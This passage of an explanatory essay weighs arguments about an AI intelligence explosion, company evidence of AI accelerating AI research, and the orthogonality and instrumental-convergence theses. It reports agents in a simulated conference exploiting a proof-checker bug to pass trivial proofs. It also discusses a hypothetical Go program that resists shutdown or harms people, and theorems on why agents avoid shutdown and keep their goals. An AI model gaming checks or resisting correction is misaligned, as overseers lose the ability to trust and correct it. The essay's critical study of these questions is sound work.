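Thorstad accepts that machines might reach human-level intelligence, but he considers the claim about the growth that would follow so extraordinary that it needs far more evidence than its defenders have offered. He notes that even a doubling every two years, which is very fast compared with most technologies, would take twenty years to produce a thousandfold gain.

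Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond. The fish near the surface are easy to catch and go first, leaving those that are deeper and more wary. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, it led to fewer than one. Thorstad argues that the growing difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so replacing human researchers with machines would not remove it.

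Such a decline doesn't by itself rule out an explosion, because the growth model already allows for it. An explosion depends on whether progress adds researchers faster than the problem gets harder. Semiconductor research effort rose 18-fold over 43 years, or by about four doublings. At one doubling every two years, transistor numbers doubled more than twenty times in that period. Each doubling of effort therefore produced about five doublings of output, which corresponds to a ratio of a to b of about 5. If each doubling of transistors also doubled research effort, Thorstad's own example would imply rapid acceleration.

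Another of his objections applies to that "if". The number of transistors in the best circuits grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If research ability also rises this slowly, doubling computing power will not double the amount of useful research.

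The comparison depends partly on the units. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which every additional 400 points multiplies the expected odds against an opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers similarly argues that if the explosion argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one. The growth model partly avoids this problem because it requires only the effect of better AI on the amount of research, which is measurable in principle. This is an advantage over Bostrom's equation, but running twice as many copies of a mediocre researcher may not double the useful research.

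Thorstad also warns against extending a curve too far. World population grew so quickly for part of the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 predicted an infinite population by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion. Growth in AI will also level off, because energy is finite and the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. But the limit need not be near the human level, and Chalmers finds it unlikely that evolution happened to stop close to the highest possible intelligence.

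Chollet argued in his 2017 essay *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A person with exceptional ability who grew up alone in the wild would not become a great scientist. In his view, no individual human can design a mind greater than their own. Civilisation develops AI through the work of many people over generations, and a single machine could no more do this alone than a single person could.

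He also pointed out that science is already a self-improving system, because discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries. Yet he argued that progress has been roughly linear, even though the number of scientists and the power of their computers have grown exponentially. This is a useful warning, but it depends on how people judge the importance of discoveries, and progress measured by transistor counts has been exponential. The argument about culture is weaker against current AI, because a model learns from much of what civilisation has written, and developers can run many copies that share results. Together, these copies could do the work of a research community rather than that of one isolated genius.

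### Chips, experiments and bottlenecks

If one part of an algorithm stays slow, it limits how fast the whole algorithm can run. Thorstad, drawing on work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, gives the example of a process in which nine-tenths of the work can be sped up and one-tenth cannot. If the nine-tenths took no time at all, the whole process would be only ten times faster. Making the nine-tenths a hundred times faster already makes the whole process about 9.2 times faster, so most of the benefit comes early.

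A tenfold speed-up could still be dangerous, since it would fit ten years of progress into one. Researchers may also redesign a process to avoid the slow part. But the example shows why millions of AI researchers wouldn't necessarily make progress millions of times faster.

Computing power is the most likely bottleneck in AI research. Researchers test an idea by training a model with it, and the most informative tests may need a large share of a company's chips. If the number of AI researchers grows a thousandfold while the stock of chips stays the same, most researchers may have to wait for an experiment to finish.

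The effect depends on how far labour can replace compute. If thinking were a perfect substitute for experiments, extra AI researchers would have their full effect on progress. If research needed labour and compute in fixed proportions, extra researchers alone would add nothing. In an intermediate case, research effort might equal the square root of the product of labour and compute. A hundred times as much labour on the same chips would then produce only ten times as much effort. In the growth model, this halves the value of a for additional labour, so a value of 1.2 would become 0.6, and growth that had been accelerating would slow down.

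Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily compute and labour can replace each other in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model suggested that they can do so fairly easily. A second model, which accounted for the growing size of experiments with the best systems, suggested that they cannot. Data on four companies over eleven years are not enough to settle which model is right. The data also come from human researchers, so they don't show how well a much larger and cheaper workforce would cope with a shortage of chips.

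More capable researchers might choose better experiments, learn more from small models, or stop unpromising training runs earlier. Better algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs. But some ideas work only at small scale, and the only way to find out is to test them on a large model. That model may have to be larger as the technology advances, which would offset some of the reduction in computation.

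### DeepMind's pathways and frictions

Genewein and colleagues treat recursive self-improvement as one of four possible pathways from AGI to superintelligence. The others are continued growth in compute, models and data, a fundamental change in AI methods, and the organisation of many AGI systems into a more capable collective. The pathways can operate together. If an intelligence explosion were impossible, superintelligence might still arrive by another pathway, though probably later.

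They also count more than a program rewriting its own code as self-improvement. In their "genetic" form, AI designs better algorithms or chips. In the "memetic" form, AI produces proofs, tools or training data that later systems can use. The game-playing program AlphaZero improved in this way, learning from its own games while its basic design stayed fixed. In the "cooperative" form, specialised AI systems divide up the work and invest the resources they save in further specialisation.

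The report lists seven frictions that could slow progress, with possible ways around each one.

| Friction | How it could slow progress | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Useful human-made data run out | Simulations, interaction and data generated by AI |
| Resources | Money, chips and energy can't grow fast enough | Revenue from AI and more efficient systems |
| Limits of neural networks | Current methods may not be enough even for AGI | New methods, perhaps found with AI's help |
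| Harder research | Easy discoveries run out | More AI researchers and better hypotheses |
| Abstraction barrier | AI recombines human concepts but can't form new ones | Learning directly from the world, or larger collectives |
| Evaluation | Nobody can reliably score superhuman work | Automated tests and AI assistance for human judges |
| Deliberate slowdown | Accidents or public opposition lead to limits | Economic and military competition may override them |

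Genewein and colleagues think that research becoming harder may slow progress only slightly. They estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, grows about tenfold a year. At that rate, developers could run 18 times as many AI researchers after little more than a year, while semiconductor companies took decades to increase their research effort that much. Part of this growth comes from buying more chips. Without the extra spending, the report more cautiously estimates that costs fall fourfold a year, so the same budget would cover 18 times as many AI researchers in about two years. The estimate covers only the thinking part of research, as the report acknowledges, so it doesn't answer the objection about experiments.

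The abstraction barrier, if it exists, would matter more. The report gives the example of a modern model trained on as much text as today, but with only the scientific knowledge that people had before Newton. According to the report, such a model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity. If new concepts require long interaction with the physical world, self-improvement can go no faster than experimental science. But people before Newton couldn't have taken that step quickly either, so the example shows only that a lot of text is not enough, not that AI would be worse than humans at forming concepts.

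Unreliable evaluation could also stop the loop, because a system can improve itself only if something distinguishes real improvements from apparent ones. The report describes a simulated conference in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though some objected and tried to alert the organisers. A self-improvement loop that rewarded the false proofs would have made the agents better at cheating rather than at mathematics.

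The report concludes that recursive improvement could stall, grow explosively or fall anywhere in between. It says today's systems already speed up AI research somewhat, for instance by making programming faster. It recommends that researchers look for "scaling laws" of recursive improvement, which would let them predict from early measurements when the gains will level off.

### If growth turns out to be slow

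Slow growth would remove much of the time pressure and make it harder for one project to gain a decisive lead. If AI doubles in capability every month, a company six months ahead of its rival has a system 64 times as capable. If doubling takes two years, the company's system is only about 19 per cent more capable. Rivals and governments would then have systems of similar strength, and could use them to check or oppose the leader's system.

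The premises about goals and resistance to correction do not depend on how quickly AI improves. Slow growth would give people more chances to discover such problems in weaker systems, but that would help only if what they learned still applied to stronger systems and they acted on it.

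## Evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research

AI companies now publish figures on how much their own models contribute to AI research, and people use these figures to support three different claims. The first is that AI does a large share of the work. The second is that models improve faster than they would if people did the research alone. The third and most ambitious is that progress would keep accelerating even if nobody hired more researchers or bought more chips, because each better model would speed up the research that improves the next one.

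Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others. AI could do most of a laboratory's tasks without speeding up its research much if the remaining tasks were a bottleneck. If AI doubled the pace of research once and the pace then stayed the same, that would be a speed-up but not a self-sustaining loop.

### Share of the work

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which introduced an R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index grades the company's research and engineering on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works without human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction under human supervision. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August,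 up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. If the models exaggerated Claude's role equally in both months, the ratings would still show the rise, but the 26 per cent figure would be too high.

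Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* calls the figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But Claude's share of the work can rise without research speeding up if a company gives agents extra tasks that nobody would have done before, such as repeating an experiment with minor changes. This may be happening at Anthropic, where about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time in August.

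OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post about research inside the company, that it had built an "automated research intern". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, the term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both set this goal and judged that it had met it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the company's count of agent workdays measures how much work it hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. OpenAI hopes to have a more capable "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that on the weekend of the announcement OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned of the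 dangers of faster progress and called for a voluntary slowdown.

### An independent test on unpublished research

The qualifier "well-defined" matters because researchers also have to decide what to study and when to give up on an idea. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could do this. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that their authors had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the tabular data given to a model have changed in character.

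For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and a separate computing allowance for experiments. Each original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. They rejected both, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

The agents did well at the engineering. They debugged faulty machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. The organisers still had to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day, and ask for more readable papers.

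Most of the failures came from poor judgement. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered and rejected six approaches within fourteen hours. With 110 hours left, it began writing a paper arguing that no detector of the required kind could exist. The agents' AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human authors later criticised. In fifteen rounds of review, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

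Anthropic has reported better results for single decisions. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a comparison in which the company's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This is consistent with the test by Kirgis and colleagues, because an agent might usually choose a sensible next experiment and still fail to notice that the project as a whole is not making progress.

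Two papers are a small sample. The graders had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that AI had written the submissions. The project's leaders include Kapoor and Narayanan, who argue that AI is a normal technology, and the team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. A second run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced similar failures, so a fault in the original set-up is a less likely explanation. But newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them on more papers.

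It is also unclear how much this kind of research matters to the companies' progress. Developers may be able to improve models greatly through tasks that a program can score, such as reducing the cost of a training run. Agents already beat human experts at some of these tasks. If most progress comes from such work, poor judgement on open-ended questions will slow AI research less than the two rejections suggest.

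### The pace of progress

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report says the company considers its research significantly faster because of AI, but does not yet believe it is twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). This is Anthropic's own judgement, but it is much more modest than some of the other figures the company has released. Its researchers estimated in the spring that Claude made them about four times as productive, and its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

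These figures may all be compatible. Suppose writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes it eight times faster. If the other half takes as long as before, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that something like this has happened at Anthropic, where people now have so much code to review that reviewing has become the bottleneck. The volume of code is also a poor measure of progress because a longer program is not necessarily a better one.

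Estimates from outside the company are also lower than fourfold. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, technical workers put the gain from AI at between 1.4 and 2 times. These answers are self-reported as well, and most people cannot reliably tell how long their work would have taken without AI.

Public data on model capabilities cannot easily show whether AI is speeding up AI research. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks progress is unlikely to stall because its trends have not flattened so far. But other inputs to progress have also grown quickly. The computing power used to train notable models has risen four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the staff of frontier laboratories grew about two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. AI's contribution could therefore be growing even if the capability trend stays steady, because other sources of progress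 could be weakening, while a steeper trend could result entirely from more chips. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI affects the speed of AI development, and uses evidence from inside the company instead. Outsiders therefore depend largely on figures that companies choose to release.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run models for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that AI is speeding up its research, since the company presumably expected a benefit from the increase, but the figure measures only the computing power used and not the resulting progress.

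### The strength of the feedback loop

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether AI's contribution is large enough to sustain itself. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute. This is different from full automation, since growth can slow down even when AI does all the research. In their model, the strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

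Loop strength = return to research × effect of AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates by itself. If it is below 1, progress slows unless people add more staff or chips.

The return to research is the ratio of a to b in the growth model described earlier. It compares the growth of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing power it takes to reach a given capability) with the growth of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the effect of better algorithms on AI at 6.5, which means that tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index.

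The remaining number, the effect of AI on research effort, is the hardest to measure. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If AI has since made research four times as productive, each point has raised productivity by about 9 per cent, which is less than the 15 per cent required.

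One cycle of the feedback loop shows why this falls short. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples and the resulting models score seven points higher. If each point raises research effort by 9 per cent, the models multiply effort by about 1.85. But with a return to research of 1, effort has to triple to keep efficiency growing at the same rate, because further improvements are harder to find. People would have to make up the difference with more staff and chips.

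The fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It reflects people's impressions of their own work, and labour is only one part of research. The survey was also about Mythos Preview, while the 16-point score difference is for a different model. However, the assumption about algorithmic progress may be too low. The review by Cunningham and colleagues includes estimates that efficiency grows 3.5-fold or even 10-fold a year when all stages of development are counted, not only pretraining. The table repeats the calculation with these figures, keeping the other assumptions the same.

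| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Loop strength if AI has doubled research productivity | Loop strength if AI has quadrupled it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 10 times | 0.59 | 1.18 |

The result exceeds 1 only when the fastest algorithmic progress is combined with the doubtful fourfold gain. Research effort may also be growing faster than the calculation assumes, especially given OpenAI's 100-fold increase, which would lower every number in the table. The evidence therefore suggests that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but the margin is small enough that changing one uncertain input could reverse this conclusion.

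The 9 per cent is also an average over 16 points, so the recent gain per point could be higher. If productivity had doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the average would be the same, but the most recent gain would be about 19 per cent a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also leave out the money AI earns, which companies can spend on chips. Including it would strengthen the loop, though it would take longer to have an effect.

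A loop that starts above 1 might later fall below it. If training involves two equally expensive steps and AI makes one of them almost free, the total cost only halves, and progress then depends on the other step. Some algorithms may also need more chips before they help. In an extreme example from the paper, capability equals training compute T multiplied by the smaller of T and algorithmic efficiency A. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing.

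The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become much better at programming, mathematics and improving its own algorithms, where programs can check the results, but improve more slowly at work that is harder to judge. In the test by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents showed good engineering but poor research judgement, which fits this pattern. Narrow progress could still be dangerous, because success at hacking is also often easy to check.

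Forecasts of self-improvement often combine predictions about automation with predictions about pace. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent probability that an AI system could build its own successor by the end of 2028. In a 2025 METR study, experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent, and experienced forecasters 8 per cent, that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Someone could consistently accept all three figures, because Clark's is about automation and the other two are about pace.

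### Measuring a self-sustaining loop

The clearest sign of a self-sustaining loop would be algorithmic efficiency growing ever faster while a company's staff and computing power stayed the same. Leading companies keep adding both, so researchers have to estimate each part of the loop separately. The companies already have much of the data needed, including the computing power used for models released since 2024 and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents.

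An experiment would be the best way to measure AI's effect on research. A company could randomly assign research teams to an older or a newer model, give them the same staff and chips, and compare their progress on real training problems. If a model one point higher on the index consistently raised research productivity by about 15 per cent, and the other estimates were right, the loop would be self-sustaining. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether the effect was growing or running into bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would indicate how easily research labour can replace computing power, and so how much a shortage of chips would weaken the loop, though they would not measure the effect of a better model.

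Outside evaluators could check the results. METR (2026) has already reviewed Anthropic's discussion of automated research in its February 2026 Risk Report. Ghaffary reports that Anthropic also plans to let evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access to internal data similar to that of employees.

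## How intelligence relates to goals

A superintelligence's effect on people will depend on its goals, whenever it arrives. Bostrom argues that it could have almost any goals (the orthogonality thesis), but he predicts that very different goals would lead to similar behaviour (the instrumental convergence thesis).

### The orthogonality thesis and its exceptions

Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He means that any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with any final goal. For example, a highly intelligent machine could have the goal of counting grains of sand, while a much less intelligent one could have the goal of curing malaria.

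Nick Bostrom writes that "more or less any" level of intelligence could be combined with "more or less any" goal, which leaves room for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal. Some combinations might not last in a system that can rewrite itself, since one that urgently wanted to be less intelligent would soon become so. These exceptions offer people little protection, because a superintelligence would have plenty of memory and few of the goals that worry people involve wanting to be less intelligent.

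Bostrom's thesis uses "intelligence" in a narrow sense, to mean skill at choosing means to ends. He illustrates this with a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at planning, for instance at booking all his dental work for Tuesdays.

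### Possible goals and likely goals

The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how probable they are. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books are not, because writers don't choose letters at random. Developers don't choose an AI's goals at random either, so the range of possible goals doesn't show which ones an AI is likely to have.

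*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending the modest claim that AI is not guaranteed to be moral and then relying on a much stronger one about the chance of hostile AI. This criticism is fair to anyone who cites the thesis alone as evidence that disaster is likely, but less fair to writers who make the two claims separately. *Instrumental Convergence*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, for example, first says that a superintelligence could in principle pursue any final goal, then adds that current methods could in practice produce a huge variety of goals, which researchers would find hard to predict or shape.

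In 2012 Bostrom also thought that a superintelligence that only wants to calculate pi was not just possible but probably easier to build than one with human-like values. This is plausible if a programmer has to write the goal by hand, because a few lines of code can specify the digits of pi, but nobody can specify human welfare that way. But developers train frontier models on human writing, which teaches the models a good deal about what people value, and then reward behaviour that people want. The goal that is easiest to write down may not be the one this training is most likely to produce.

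He also did not think that a superintelligence's goals would be unpredictable. If its designers managed to give it the goal they intended, people could predict its behaviour from that goal. If it began as a copy of a human brain, it might inherit the person's motives. A model trained on the writing of millions of people fits neither case well, because its developers don't specify its goals exactly and it isn't a copy of any one person.

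### Whether a superintelligence would discover morality

Many people expect wisdom to come with intelligence. If there are moral truths, a mind much better than ours at discovering truths should find them, and might then act on them. This would keep people safe only if such truths exist, a sufficiently intelligent system is bound to discover them, the discovery motivates it strongly enough to override its other goals, and the truths require it to treat people well.

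The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume would have rejected the step about motivation, because he thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. On his view, a system could know that cruelty is wrong, just as it knows the boiling point of water, and have no wish to avoid cruelty. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) attributes roughly the opposite view to Immanuel Kant, that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it.

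Bostrom draws support from Hume, but his thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong. A stronger desire might outweigh a moral belief, as when someone convinced by the case for vegetarianism still orders a steak. An extremely intelligent system might also never acquire the beliefs that motivate people.

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician then at the University of Oxford, defended the orthogonality thesis in 2013 by asking what would follow if it were false. There would have to be some goals that nobody could give to a highly intelligent agent. Yet people could presumably build a system that only answers questions about how to achieve such a goal, and connect it to a machine that carries out the answers. Anyone who rejects the thesis has to explain what would prevent this. A critic might say that the system would refuse to answer, but then it would already have preferences of its own, and the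 critic would still have to explain why every intelligent system must have them. Armstrong's argument is a strong defence of the claim that such an agent is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone would build one by accident.

The last assumption, that moral truths would protect people, is also open to doubt. Müller and Cannon mention some arguments that human extinction would be the ethically best outcome, although they don't advocate it. A system that accepted such an argument and acted on it could kill everyone while following what it took to be morality. People could rely on moral discovery for safety only if they knew in advance what the system would discover.

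### Müller and Cannon's charge of ambiguity

Müller and Cannon also object, more basically, that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control relies on general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater. The orthogonality thesis relies on instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goal a system has been given. If the word changes its meaning between premises, the conclusion does not follow, just as "banks hold money" and "rivers have banks" do not imply that rivers hold money.

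They then test whether a single sense of "intelligence" could work in both premises. One candidate is general intelligence, which lets people reflect on their goals. Someone brought up to count grains of sand, for example, might eventually decide that this was a waste of a life. A system that greatly exceeds people in cognitive ability should be able to do the same, so it is no longer obvious that it could keep just any goal.

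Suppose instead that the intelligence in question is instrumental. Go programs already have superhuman instrumental intelligence within their game, and they are harmless because they never consider anything except the board. To illustrate what would have to change for one to become dangerous, Müller and Cannon imagine a much-improved program called AlphaGo+++, which realises that it cannot win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why a system that can think so far beyond the board would never realise that stabbing people hurts them and should be avoided, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to assume that the program could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

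This example conflates understanding a thought with being moved by it. AlphaGo+++ would almost certainly learn that stabbing hurts people, because knowing this helps predict how people will behave. It could also write a good essay on why some things matter more than Go and still keep playing Go. Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence is based on performance, and a system can perform well at moral reasoning without adopting its conclusions as goals. Both premises could therefore use "intelligence" in the same sense. Müller and Cannon consider a similar repair, in which the system has moral insight without moral motivation. They accept that this is possible but think it needs much more argument.

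Reflecting on goals also requires a standard to judge them by. A system that cares only about winning at Go would judge a proposed new goal by how many games it would win after adopting it, and protecting people would score badly. People can criticise their own goals partly because they have many and can use some to judge others. A trained system might also have many partly conflicting goals, and could then revise some of them as people do. It would be hard to predict which goals it would end up with.

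The objection has some force because it shows that orthogonality is not true of general intelligence simply by definition. But a system that can revise its goals will not necessarily choose safe ones. Müller and Cannon themselves accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would have "basic AI drives", which Bostrom quotes him as describing as tendencies that "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". *Instrumental succession*, a paper on the gradual transfer of agency to AI, explains that Omohundro did not mean a conscious urge. Some readers still objected that the words "drive", "want" and "try" made machines sound too human.

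Bostrom therefore wrote instead of instrumental values, which would be useful for a wide range of goals and situations. In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares compare these values to fuel stops, which almost all drivers have to make at some point, whatever their destination. The table gives Bostrom's five examples with some of the exceptions he allows.

| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it might not |
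|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An agent that still exists can keep working towards its goal | A copy can do the work just as well |
| Goal preservation | A future self with the same goal will continue the work | Others will cooperate only if the agent adopts a new goal, such as keeping its promises |
| Cognitive enhancement | Better thinking leads to better decisions | The agent can rely on expert advice, or the improvement costs too much |
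| Better technology | The agent gets more from the same inputs | Developing and adopting the technology costs more than it is worth |
| Resource acquisition | Most projects need matter, energy or computing power | Resources are expensive to collect, or rivals already hold them |

Some of the exceptions occur in nature. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs.

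Limited goals offer less protection than one might expect, because an agent could keep using resources to check that it has met them. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could check the count and whether each paperclip meets the specification, and then check again. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but the agent might never stop if it had nothing better to do. This argument assumes that checking uses up nothing the agent cares about. Even a slight preference for saving energy would eventually end the checks.

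Whether an agent pursues anything on this list depends partly on how much effort it takes. Bostrom thinks the effort could become very small for a superintelligence with mature technology and no serious rivals. A single self-copying spacecraft might be enough to start collecting resources from much of the observable universe. An agent without such technology may find expansion not worth the effort. Bostrom also admits that competition between several superintelligences would complicate this analysis in ways nobody fully understands.

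Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, points out that Bostrom's thesis combines the claim that certain things would help an agent achieve its goal with the claim that the agent will pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses himself as an example of the difference. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money.

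*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote", or help achieve, a goal, and that neither of the two main kinds of account supports a version that implies danger. On a probabilistic account, for example, an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Taking over a power station might promote a system's goal by raising its chance of success from 99.0 to 99.1 per cent, but the system might still have better options.

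### A theorem about keeping options open

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to give convergence a mathematical basis in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). A policy is a rule that gives an action for every situation, and an optimal policy achieves a given goal as well as possible.

A small example shows how the main result works. Suppose a system can take one of two actions. The first leads to shutdown, and the second lets it choose any of three other outcomes. If the values of all four outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best, so the best outcome requires the second action three times in four. An optimal system will avoid shutdown in all those cases, even though nobody gave it the goal of surviving. If the second action offered 99 outcomes, the system would avoid shutdown 99 times in a hundred.

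The same count works without any assumption about probability. Any four different values can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in six of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. The theorem generalises this counting to show that, in environments with the right symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep more options open.

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* measures the power of a position by how well an agent could do from there on average, across many goals. If each outcome's value is a random number between 0 and 1, the best of three outcomes has an average value of 3/4 and the best of two an average of 2/3. However, an action that leads to a more powerful position is not always more likely to be optimal. The paper gives an example in which one action leads to a position with a power of 3/4 and another to a position with a power of 2/3,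 but the first action is not more likely to be optimal. This could happen if both positions give access to outcomes A and B, only the first gives access to C, and A and B take slightly longer to reach from the first. The first action would then be optimal only if C was the best outcome.

The theorem is correct, but for several reasons we can conclude little from it about trained systems. One reason is that it gives every goal equal weight, much as the no-free-lunch theorems do with learning problems. Training makes some goals far more likely than others. In the four-outcome example, the odds against a goal that favours shutdown are three to one. If training made each such goal nine times as likely as each of the others, the odds would become three to one in favour, and the system would usually accept shutdown. Training could also push the odds the other way, for instance by rewarding a system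 for finishing tasks whatever the consequences.

The result also depends on how one divides up the outcomes. Suppose the first action let the system choose between three forms of shutdown, and its goal could make it prefer one form to another. Each action would then allow three outcomes, and the preference for avoiding shutdown would disappear.

Finally, a trained system does not follow an optimal policy. Training stops once a network performs well enough, and the network may repeat behaviour that worked in training without comparing all its options. Turner himself later cautioned against using the theorem to predict how trained systems behave, because training need not produce an optimal policy for any goal.

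### Gallow's test with random desires

Gallow tests Bostrom's list more directly. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, assumes that nothing is known about her desires, and asks which choices random desires would favour. Sia's desires assign a value to every way the world could turn out, and each value is independent of the rest.

If Sia has only two options, random desires are just as likely to favour either one. With more options, he found three biases. One is that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected value of an act with several possible results is an average of several random numbers, so it tends to fall in the middle. An act with one certain result is more often the best option, and also more often the worst. The effect can be small. In one illustration with three options, the probabilities of choosing each are 38, 33 and 29 per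 cent. This bias may even work against one of Bostrom's instrumental goals, intelligence enhancement, because an agent that enhances its own intelligence cannot be sure what it will choose afterwards.

Sia is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them. Suppose she can keep them and choose between A and B, or change them in a way that guarantees she will choose A. She may care about the change itself, so there are three possible outcomes: A with her old desires, B with her old desires, and A with new ones. Two of the three require keeping her desires, so the outcome she likes best is more likely to be one of those. This supports the part of Bostrom's list that matters most for correction, although Gallow doesn't claim that every decision works this way.

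The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices later. If Sia can take today's prize or wait for any of nine others, and all ten have random values, she will wait nine times in ten. This resembles Turner's result, but Gallow shows it is not a bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. Each time she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing leads to more possible choices, so random desires make her more likely to play.

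He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is mostly false, as he finds no general bias towards self-preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. He also warns that an outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. For example, someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither.

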